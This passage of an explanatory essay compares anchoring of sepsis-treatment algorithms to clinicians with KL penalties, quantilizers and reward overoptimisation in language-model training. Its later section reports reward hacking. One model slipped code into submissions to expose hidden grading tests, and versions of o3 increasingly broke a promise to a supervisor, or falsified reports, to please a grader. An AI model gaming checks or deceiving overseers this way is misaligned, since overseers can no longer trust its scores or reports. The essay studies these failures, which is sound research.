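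In complex cases, doctors most wanted what one of them called "true data", meaning concrete results from similar patients. Doctors in the eye-tracking study had been less enthusiastic about individual examples. They rated an explanation based on three influential training cases 1.4 out of 4 for usefulness, compared with 3.2 for the explanations overall. A reviewer would learn more from totals, since anyone who saw that the advice for the heart surgery patient rested on only six earlier patients could discount it immediately.

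But such totals can also make a confounded comparison more persuasive. The program in the reasoning-cues study found the 100 most similar patients and compared outcomes between the treatments they had received. One doctor chose diuretics because the suggestion was "based on data from 100 patients", but the result for a single treatment could come from as few as ten of them. The comparison did not adjust for whatever had led doctors to treat those patients differently.

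### Offering options, or reviewing only large departures

Set-valued policies offer the doctor several acceptable treatments. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* reports a randomised test of this idea with 228 American critical care physicians, who chose treatments for up to six complex cases. Five experts had rated every possible treatment, and the top-rated ones counted as optimal.

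| Advice | Optimal choices | Optimal choices if doctors had always followed it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

None of the types of advice significantly improved doctors' decisions compared with no advice, though the single recommendation came close (p = 0.077) and was significantly better than the list of options to avoid. When a single recommendation was poor, doctors often chose a neighbouring treatment, such as the same fluid with a different level of vasopressor, which was usually better. When they saw several options, they tended to pick one from the list whether or not the list was good. Giving doctors several options may therefore protect patients less than it seems to.

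The experiment shows that doctors can improve on bad advice. But a decision counts as good only if experts already agree with it, so a better departure would count as a mistake if the experts didn't recognise that it was better. The simulation has the same limit, because specialists judged which doses were unsafe.

Doctors may also be most willing to listen to a program when its advice is weakest. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, five clinicians were sceptical of AI for routine steps in treating sepsis and more open to it for complex decisions. The group was very small, but the reasoning-cues study found much the same. Yet the program from the 228-physician experiment, when its value was estimated from records, scored 2.97 points above doctors overall but 2.98 points below them for patients with abnormal results in many organ systems. That shortfall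 could be due to chance, but the drop between these patients and the rest was statistically significant.

Another proposal is to reserve review for large departures, so that doctors focus on the decisions where a mistake would do most harm. This fits the argument in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) that more immediate and irreversible actions should require stronger evidence. Doctors are also best at catching large errors, although a hazard test could block many of these automatically. But small departures would go unchecked and could add up. An extra 100 mL of fluid in every four-hour block comes to 1.8 litres over three days.

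Developers could also use the reviews to improve the program. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) describes earlier work as treating a doctor's deviation from the program as the doctor's error, and instead learns from the recommendations that doctors override. It aims to make overrides less common as the program learns doctors' judgement. The program may improve if doctors override advice because of something they see in the patient. But if they override it out of habit, the program will learn the habit and stop recommending the departures that review was supposed to assess.

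Patients receive whatever doctors decide after seeing the advice, so a trial has to compare doctors who have the program with doctors who don't. When doctors review the advice cautiously, the trial needs many more patients. Suppose a program's departures would lower mortality from 18% to 10% if doctors always followed them, but seeing the advice changes treatment for only 9% of patients, in line with the rise in agreement from 33% to 42%. Mortality would then fall by about 0.7 points, and the trial would need about 88,000 patients instead of 580. Making the advice the default order, as VASSPR did with its thresholds, would lead doctors to follow it more often, but they would also follow more of the bad advice.

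## What does this teach about keeping other AI systems close to human behaviour?

Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots, also use anchors. During training, they penalise a model for moving away from a reference model built from human writing, so that its answers can improve without becoming strange. Because they can train the same model many times under different penalties and grade the results, they have measured how anchors fail in far more detail than anyone could with patients.

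### How developers anchor a language model

A language model first learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a vast amount of human writing. Developers then usually train it on examples of good answers, and the result serves as the reference model. People compare pairs of answers, and developers use their choices to train a *reward model*, a separate network that scores answers. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A prompt corresponds to a patient's state, an answer to a treatment, and the reference model to the clinicians' behaviour policy.

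The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a model trained only on the reward model's score may exploit the reward model's errors. RLHF therefore usually subtracts the same KL penalty that some anchored treatment policies use. The score normally arrives once the answer is complete, while the penalty builds up token by token. If the reference model gives a token a probability of 5% and the trained model gives it 50%, choosing that token adds log 10, or about 2.3, to the penalty. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the best policy under this penalty as a Bayesian update, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

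The penalty serves a partly different purpose in each field. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) explains that methods which learn from another policy's data use the penalty to keep their value estimates reliable. In RLHF, the reward model scores new answers that the model produces during training, so developers know how well the model is doing by that score. The penalty is used there because the score only approximates what people want. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) makes the same distinction and calls the resemblance between its work on faulty rewards and offline reinforcement learning "superficial".

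They are right about the main difference, but the two problems overlap. A reward model learns from comparisons of particular answers, so it has little evidence about answers unlike those, much as the AI Clinician had little evidence about a treatment that only six patients had received. Treatment programs can also have faulty rewards. OVISS, for example, gained points for replacing one vasopressor with another. The parallels with the sepsis programs are inferences from two separate bodies of research, except those already drawn in a paper.

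### Sampling from the better human choices

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, proposed a different way to keep an AI close to human behaviour, called a *quantilizer*. It ranks the actions a person might take by their estimated value, then picks at random from the top fraction $q$ of them, weighted by how often people choose each one. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes a quantilizer as a compromise between a human and a program that maximises its score.

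In the example from the discussion of anchors, doctors give treatment A to 70% of patients, B to 25% and C to 5%, with estimated survival of 80%, 82% and 95%. A quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ takes the top 10% of the doctors' choices, which is all of C's 5% and another 5% from B, so it gives B and C half the time each. The last column again shows the results if C's estimate is wrong and only 70% of its patients survive.

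| $q$ | A | B | C | Estimated survival | Real survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 70% | 25% | 5% | 81.3% | 80.0% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 83.3% | 16.7% | 84.2% | 80.0% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 50% | 50% | 88.5% | 76.0% |
| 0.05 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 95.0% | 70.0% |

Under imitation, the estimate is too high by 1.25 points. At $q = 0.1$ it is too high by 12.5 points, exactly ten times as much. It can't be worse than that, because a quantilizer never chooses an action more than $1/q$ times as often as people do. If $D(a)$ is the human frequency of an action, $Q(a)$ the quantilizer's, and $c(a) \ge 0$ the harm that the estimate leaves out, then

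$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a)$$

If people would do something disastrous once in a million decisions, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ would do it at most once in 10,000. This limit holds no matter how much the quantilizer overestimates the value of the disastrous action. A KL penalty doesn't guarantee such a limit, because a large enough error in the estimated value can outweigh the penalty.

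Carey (2019) shows in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* that the guarantee requires a limit on how far the score can understate an action's real worth. If errors can be unlimited in both directions, only imitation has a guaranteed minimum performance.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with faulty scores. One task rewarded a walking robot for leaning forward, and a program trained only on that score learned to fall over. Quantilizers did better than programs trained only on the score in all three tasks. They clearly beat imitation on the walking robot task, but did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two, a car in a valley and a pinball game. Pinball was the only task where the theory offered a guarantee. In practice, a quantilizer has to learn the human distribution from examples, and Carey notes that the guarantee doesn't cover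 errors in this learning.

### A higher score and worse answers

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens as a language model moves away from its starting point. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold standard" reward model in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these labels to train smaller proxy reward models. They then optimised language models against the proxies and tracked both the proxy and gold-standard scores.

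The proxy score kept rising. The gold score rose, reached a peak and fell. One of their methods, best-of-$n$, generates $n$ answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. For this method, the gold score followed

$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

where $\alpha$ reflects the early benefit of optimising and $\beta$ the growing cost of the proxy's errors. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the gold score peaks at a KL divergence of 6.25, and at 25 the model is no better than when it started. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data with $n$ up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall, but used far more divergence to get there.

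At any given KL divergence, models trained with the KL penalty had the same gold score as models trained without it, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. It also raised the proxy score at that divergence, which widened the gap between apparent and real quality. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their settings. They also pointed out that a small, well-targeted change can greatly alter a model's behaviour while barely increasing the KL divergence.

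The problem also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same kind of curve fits methods that train the language model directly on people's preferences. Correcting for the models' tendency to write longer answers did not remove the decline.

How far should a model move, given the amount of feedback available? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat the true value of each possible answer as an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. They prove that with $M$ comparisons and a divergence limit of $K$, the average gain over the reference model is at most

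$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of answers relevant to a given prompt. The logarithm appears because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, and the best of many draws from a bell curve improves very slowly as the number of draws grows. If every answer were relevant, 1,000 comparisons would support a divergence of about 7.6, and a million would support about 14.5. A thousand times as much feedback would therefore not quite double the useful distance, and would raise the maximum gain by only 38%.

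The assumption of independent draws is strong, because real answers share features and feedback on one carries information about others. But the predicted pattern also fitted experiments in which a 70-billion-parameter reward model labelled up to 300,000 pairs of answers to general prompts.

A more accurate AI judge does not always train a better model. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained language models to judge pairs of short stories, then used these judges to train other models to write. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict were more accurate on a fixed set of stories than judges that answered at once. But the judges that answered at once produced the better writing models in seven of eight matched comparisons.

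In one run with a reasoning judge, the writing model's rating climbed to 803 and then fell to 501, below the 542 of a model whose judge had received no special training. The rating fell even though the method penalised distance from a reference model throughout. The ratings came from a larger model, not readers. Its choices had matched Reddit users' votes on 79% of held-out pairs of human stories, but nobody knows how well they match people's taste in machine-written ones.

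Similarly, the AI Clinician's model of patients' progress matched the overall death rate but could still be wrong about rare treatments. In both intensive care and AI alignment, accuracy on existing data is weak evidence of accuracy on whatever an optimiser will select. Sepsis researchers lacked the gold curve, which would have shown where a policy's real value began to fall as it moved away from what clinicians do.

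### When a small distance is enough

Kwa and colleagues show that whether a tight enough anchor is safe depends on how the reward model's errors are distributed. Suppose the reward is the true value of an answer plus an error. If the errors are *light-tailed*, larger errors become rarer at least exponentially fast, while if they are *heavy-tailed*, larger errors become rarer more slowly than that.

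For example, suppose the reference model's chance of producing an answer with an error above $t$ is $1/t^2$ in a heavy-tailed case and $e^{-t}$ in a light-tailed one. Suppose also that a policy produces such answers just often enough to raise its average reward by about 10 points.

| Size of error | How often the policy exploits it | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.60 | 9.7 |
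| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 | 10.0 |

In the heavy-tailed case, the policy can get the same extra reward at almost no distance from the reference model, because the larger the errors it exploits, the less often it needs to exploit them. Its answers are otherwise unchanged, so its true value is no higher than before. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. A quantilizer would prevent it by limiting how often each answer occurs relative to the reference model. In the table's second row, the policy gives the overrated answers 10,000 times as often as the reference model does, while a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ could give them at most ten times as often.

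Kwa and colleagues also prove a more encouraging result. If errors are light-tailed and unrelated to true value, and true value has no upper limit, then loosening the penalty can raise true value without limit. The scores of two open reward models they examined looked light-tailed. They also searched for strings of text that one of the models scored undeservedly high. Using the best of these 1% of the time would produce a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. But they doubt that errors are unrelated to true value, and warn that future rewards may be heavy-tailed. Developers can rule out this failure by capping the reward. The sepsis programs that scored only survival had such a cap, at +100 per patient.

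### An imitation is not the person

Anchors usually tie a policy to a model of people, because nobody can consult the people themselves at every step. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this substitution matters most in new situations. Training an imitator makes it give reasonable probability to whatever people do, but doesn't make it rule out everything they would never do.

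An ideal imitator that had watched someone for years would keep every explanation that fits what it saw, giving more weight to simpler ones. One explanation describes the person's usual behaviour. Another adds that after some event that has never happened, the person will do whatever earns the most reward. Both fit the past equally well, but if the addition takes 20 bits to describe, the second gets about a millionth of the weight of the first.

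A policy can wait for the event and then follow the second explanation. The resulting KL divergence is at most about 14, the natural logarithm of a million, however long the policy continues afterwards. More observation hardly helps, because the event is by definition missing from the data, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the supply of simple unprecedented events shrinks extremely slowly.

No computer could run their theoretical imitator, so they tested part of the argument with Mixtral, an open language model. A copy of Mixtral wrote a student's lines, and a policy anchored to Mixtral wrote the teacher's. The policy earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward.

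With a total KL budget of 20 for each conversation, the teacher learned to say nothing, and the student then did the same. The policy used most of this budget on the first few silences. After that, Mixtral predicted more silence, so staying silent used almost no more of the budget. Another language model compared the conversations and preferred the unmodified teacher 89% of the time. Even with a budget of 10, the policy used most of it on empty replies, with partial success.

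Cohen and colleagues then lengthened the conversations without raising the total budget, which lowered the average divergence per token. The empty replies were at least as frequent as before. They conclude that developers should track the total divergence rather than the average per token. The sepsis program by Pei and colleagues had a limit of about 1.2 per decision, which allows a total of nearly 22 over three days of care. Divergences in such different settings aren't directly comparable, but a modest limit per decision can evidently permit a very different course of treatment.

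As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that considers several plausible explanations of a person's behaviour and gives each action the lowest probability it has under any of them. Where the explanations disagree, the probabilities sum to less than one, and the imitator asks a person for help with the remaining probability. Nobody yet knows how to build this efficiently. SPIBB follows a similar principle using simple counts. Where there are few relevant records, it copies what clinicians did in the past, but it doesn't ask a clinician what to do now.

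Even a perfect imitation of people would reproduce their mistakes, such as the large ventilator breaths that doctors once used. A quantilizer has the same limitation, because it guarantees only that expected harm is at most $1/q$ times what people already cause. If 2% of people's choices are harmful, a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ could make harmful choices up to 20% of the time. MIRI therefore stresses that the method depends strongly on the distribution of actions it starts from.

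### Small changes that add up

Anchoring a policy's actions to a reference policy can fail even when the two stay close at every step. Laidlaw and colleagues demonstrate this in a simulator of type 1 diabetes, where a program gives insulin. The true reward measured the patient's health, but the program's reward prioritized spending less on insulin. Giving slightly less insulin than the reference policy changes each action only a little, but over time it takes blood sugar far outside the healthy range.

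Researchers compared the usual anchor, which penalises differences in the actions chosen, with one that penalises differences in how often the policy visits each combination of state and action.

| Training | True reward (thousands, higher is better) |
|---|---|
| Reference policy | −72.6 |
| Faulty reward, no anchor | −599.0 |
| KL anchor on actions | −73.4 |
| Chi-squared anchor on actions | −74.8 |
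| KL anchor on states and actions visited | −48.9 |
| Chi-squared anchor on states and actions visited | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −43.4 |

The anchors on actions prevented a disaster but brought no improvement. The best anchor on states and actions achieved about 86% of the gain from training on the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues chose the strength of each anchor using the true reward, which a developer with a faulty reward would not have. But anchors on states did well across a wider range of strengths than anchors on actions did, so they depend less on choosing the right strength.

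They prove a lower limit on the real improvement as well. Let $r$ be the correlation between the faulty and true rewards under the reference policy, and measure both gains in standard deviations. Then

$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{apparent gain} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

where $\chi^2$ is the divergence between the states and actions that the two policies visit. With a correlation of 0.8, an apparent gain of 1 and a divergence of 1, the true gain is at least 0.5. If the divergence is 4, the limit falls to −0.25 and no longer guarantees any improvement. Laidlaw and colleagues also show that almost no anchor on actions alone can provide such a guarantee.

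The two kinds of anchor are equivalent when a chatbot gives a single answer. They differ for agents, programs that take many steps on a user's behalf, and Laidlaw and colleagues expect the difference to matter more as developers train language models for such work. Sepsis treatment is also a long sequence of decisions, but a researcher who has only records can't observe which states a new policy would lead to. Estimating those states requires a model of the patient, and the same scarce data limit that model.

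Quantilizers have a similar difficulty. If a program picks from the top half of human choices at each of 18 decisions, some sequences can become $2^{18}$, or about 262,000, times as likely as they are under human behaviour. To limit the increase to tenfold over the whole sequence, the program would have to pick from the top 88% at every step, which is close to imitation. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* instead applies the limit to the choice of a whole policy, in a setting with an unknown penalty at each step. It shows that computing such a policy is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimisation.

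### When a program can check the answer

Developers increasingly train models to reason on tasks where a program can check the result, such as mathematics problems with known answers or code that has to pass tests. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. If the check is right, there is less need to keep the model close to human behaviour, because it can try new approaches and the program can test whether they work.

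Published objectives differ on whether to keep the KL penalty as an anchor. *Masked-and-Reordered Self-Supervision for Reinforcement Learning from Verifiable Rewards* (2025) and *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) subtract one, and *Sparsity Curse* (2026) describes it as commonly added. *ReLaX* (2025) and *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026) define the objective as expected reward alone. The penalty is therefore no longer a standard part of the method, though these formulas don't show what the largest developers do in their main training runs.

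Some of the remaining penalties also constrain the model less than they appear to. *Masked-and-Reordered Self-Supervision* allows the reference model to be a moving average of the trained model's own recent versions. This steadies training, but the reference moves with the model, so over a long run the penalty doesn't limit how far the model gets from the original.

*ReLaX* argues that automatic checks avoid the reward hacking seen with human preferences, in which a model raises its score in ways its designers didn't want. That is true only if passing the check is the same as doing the task. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol slipped code into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests that would grade it.

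In their own study, they examined whether training teaches models to please whatever grades them. This is hard to observe because, whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend, a model that optimises for good grades behaves the same as one that follows the developers' intentions. They made two copies of a model and trained each on a different set of invented documents. One set described an automated grader that rewarded finishing the task at all costs and an OpenAI leadership that wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences.

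They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and can then complete its task only by breaking that promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
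| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The grader's supposed preference made a difference of 16 percentage points early in training and 78 points late. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, showed the same pattern. On coding style, the models also sided with the grader more as training went on, while their choices between other authorities, such as users and leadership, changed little. The increase was small or uncertain on some coding tasks, and Højmark and colleagues limit their conclusions to the kinds of task they tested. They did not vary a KL penalty, so the study can't show whether such an anchor would have prevented the change.

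OVISS had a simpler version of this problem, because a dosing program has no concept of a grader to please. It could still gain points whether or not patients recovered. In both cases, no one could tell from a high score that the score had diverged from the goal.

Closeness to human behaviour can't show why a model acts as it does. A model that keeps its promises because it expects a reward for honesty looks the same as one that would keep them anyway. Likewise, the sepsis program that copied doctors most closely also reduced treatment as patients' lactate rose.

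### Testing by intervention, and where the comparison fails

Højmark and colleagues could separate the two explanations only by intervening, so they altered what the model had learned about its grader and checked whether its behaviour changed. VASSPR, the randomised vasopressin trial, likewise intervened by assigning the treatment threshold.

The most important limit on the comparison is that developers of language models can experiment far more easily than doctors can. A developer can generate a million new answers overnight and have people or programs grade them without harming anyone. A sepsis researcher can't withhold treatment from patients in septic shock to see what happens. Developers can also collect new feedback as the model changes, so their evidence need not be limited to behaviour close to that of the original reference model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*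 (2026) reports that retraining reward models on new feedback slows over-optimisation, although each round helps less than the one before.

Intensive care also provides a better human baseline than raw text does. Its records come from trained professionals trying to keep patients alive, and researchers know how many of those patients died, so staying close to clinicians has a known and fairly good result. Human writing includes lies, abuse and confident mistakes, and nobody has a comparable measure of how well it serves readers. This is one reason to anchor a language model to a version already trained on selected examples. For tasks that no person can do, there may be no human behaviour to stay close to, and Cohen and colleagues accept that their proposal would limit how far a system could outperform people.

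Some outputs don't need to be kept close to human behaviour, because a program can check them completely. For example, the program Lean can check every step of a mathematical proof written in its language. The proof can look nothing like a human mathematician's work, as long as people confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem they meant. No program can check a dose of vasopressin this way, because nobody can calculate its effect on a given patient.

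Most uses of AI fall between these two cases. Developers can grade a summary or a piece of code within minutes, but they can't quickly grade advice about a career or a company's strategy, because its effects may take years to appear and nobody can rerun the events it influences. For that kind of work, sepsis treatment is a closer guide than mathematics. A reward model may give higher scores to a learned system's departures from human practice, and the people who trained the system may  also judge them better, long before anyone knows whether they improve results.
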